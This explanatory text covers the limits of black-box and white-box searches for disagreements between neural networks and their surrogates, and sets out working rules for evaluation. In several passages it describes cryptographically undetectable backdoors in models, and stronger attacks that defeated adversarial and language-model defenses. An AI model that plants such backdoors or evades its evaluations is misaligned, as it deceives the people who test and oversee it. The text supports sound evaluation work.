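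Two different searches can also serve as a rough check on each other. Suppose search A finds 40 kinds of disagreement in an early version of a surrogate, search B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Search A found 12 of B's 30, so its detection rate is about 40%. If its 40 kinds are about 40% of the total, that suggests there are about 100, and the two searches together found 58. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But if both searches favor the same easy disagreements, the overlap will be too large and the estimated detection rate too high.

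### What queries alone can't find

A black-box search can run the two models but can't look inside them. Suppose they disagree on exactly one of N inputs and their outputs give no hint of which one. Then k different queries find it with probability k/N. Learning from earlier queries doesn't help, because every query before the right one shows only that the models agree on that input. Finding the disagreement with 95% probability takes 0.95N queries.

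In the twenty-bit example, 10,000 queries that find no disagreement lower the probability that one exists only from 50% to 49.8%. GPT-2's vocabulary allows around 10^94 different 20-token prompts, so no feasible number of queries would noticeably change that probability.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar limit for a hidden condition that holds on a fraction ε of inputs. In the worst case, m queries have at most an mε chance of including an input that meets the condition, however the tester chooses them. If ε is one in 1,000, a hundred queries have at most a 10% chance.

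This limit applies when the inputs that meet the condition follow no pattern the tester can use. Natural disagreements often follow one, which is why a mutation search could find a compressed network's disagreements in far fewer queries than random sampling. But cryptographic results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imply that someone can deliberately build differences that no efficient black-box search will find. A failed search is therefore better evidence about a network the tester trained than about one from an untrusted supplier.

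### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the weights can follow gradients, see which components an input activates, and sometimes read off a rule, such as the exception in the twenty-bit example. For small enough networks and domains, the weights also make a proof of agreement possible.

Srivastava also considers a tester who has a probe, a classifier that uses the network's internal activations to detect the hidden condition. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy now depends on the probe's quality,

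γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of inputs with the condition that the probe catches, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it correctly clears. A probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a γ of 0.85. Halving γ quadruples the number of samples.

However, the tester must already have a probe for the right condition, and the calculation assumes samples from actual use. A tester with those samples could run both models on them and measure the disagreement rate directly. About 740 independent samples would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

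Having the weights doesn't guarantee a better surrogate either. Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra write a formula to stand in for each model, typically with about 128 terms. For two neural networks, they repeated this with access to the weights. The formulas then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% with queries alone. The comparison was small and measured average agreement rather than the ability to find rare disagreements.

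Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model no efficient test can distinguish a tampered model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

### Lessons from robustness testing

Failed searches for adversarial examples have a long record of giving false reassurance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven seemed to work because they disrupted the gradients that searches followed. Adversarial examples still existed, and searches designed to get around the disruption defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

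Athalye and colleagues list signs that a gradient search isn't working properly. Most of them carry over to searches for disagreements:

- Random sampling finds disagreements that the gradient search misses.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- A search without gradients does better than one with them.
- Allowing much larger changes to the input doesn't produce more disagreements.

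Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that the gradients were reliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against this, because a defense can disrupt gradients without showing the usual signs.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew on many broken defenses to write a longer checklist for researchers. They recommend adapting searches to the defense, checking that doubling the number of steps finds nothing new, and trying new searches on models broken on purpose. They warn that there are probably completely ineffective defenses that would satisfy every item.

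The checklist's best-known successor is AutoAttack, a program that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to the checklist's advice. It runs four different searches with fixed settings and automatically checks whether they have converged. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is now the standard tool for RobustBench, the main benchmark in the field.

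Fixed settings make it harder to choose a weak search, whether by accident or on purpose, but they also mean that nobody has adapted the search to the model. Zimmermann and colleagues tested parts of AutoAttack on two of their 13 defenses. Both searches greatly reduced the network's measured robustness, but neither passed the test with planted examples, so a better search might have reduced it further. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness results remain particularly sensitive to how researchers set up the attack.

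The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger searches to defeat 12 recent defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

People who build surrogates can block a search, usually by accident, for example by choosing a decision tree, which has no useful gradient.

### Working rules

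Only a proof or a check of every input can establish that the surrogate and the original network agree everywhere. After a search finds no disagreement, Bayes' rule brings the probability that one exists to zero only if the search's detection rate is 100%. The following rules don't remove this limit, but they make a failed search better evidence of agreement and easier for others to judge.

**The tester should fix the tolerance and the input domain before searching.** Otherwise, a tester who finds a KL divergence of 0.9 can set the tolerance at 1, or drop a sentence from the domain because the surrogate and the network disagree on it. For a circuit, the tester should also fix the ablation. Carlini and colleagues ask for a claim's conditions to be stated in advance so that an experiment can refute it. Liu and Yang set their rules before any audit. Of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported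 and they could check, 60% failed the test. They later found that most of these problems were real but too small to pass. Because they set the rules first, readers can see both the failure and the explanation. Narrowing the domain also means that the universal claim covers fewer inputs, occasionally few enough to check them all.

It helps to plot the largest disagreement found against the search budget. If the curve is still rising, the search stopped too soon. The adversary that looked for the worst masks reached a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps but 40.2 after 320. A flat curve is more encouraging, but the search may still have stopped too soon. In one automaton extraction, the search went 85 seconds without a counterexample before it found "aca11". Someone who doubled the budget from 20 seconds to 40 would have seen no change and might have stopped there.

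**Different kinds of search are worth combining.** Two searches that each miss 10% of disagreements will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. A better combination might be a gradient search, a mutation search and a person who has read the surrogate. The tester can plant faults to check whether one search finds what another misses. All of the searches may still miss the same disagreements, especially those caused by kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

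A tester should keep one search out of the refinement loop so that it remains an independent test. Carlini and colleagues give similar advice about defenses, which can become resistant to the attack used in training but remain vulnerable to others. If the tester repairs the surrogate using a counterexample from the held-out search, that search is no longer independent, and the next version needs a new one. The supply of different searches is limited, so a surrogate that needs many repairs becomes harder to test convincingly.

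A report of agreement should give the share of planted disagreements that the search detected, and the search budget, including the number of queries or steps, the starting points, the settings and any abandoned runs. Without these details, "We found no disagreements" could describe ten minutes of work or ten weeks. A more useful report would be: "Three searches of a million queries each found no KL divergence above 1 on this template. Together they found 55 of 60 planted disagreements that each affect one input in 10,000, and 4 of 60 that each affect one in a million." If the planted disagreements resemble natural ones, a reader who initially gave each kind a 50% chance of being present would now put that chance at about 8% for the more common kind and 48% for the rarer kind.
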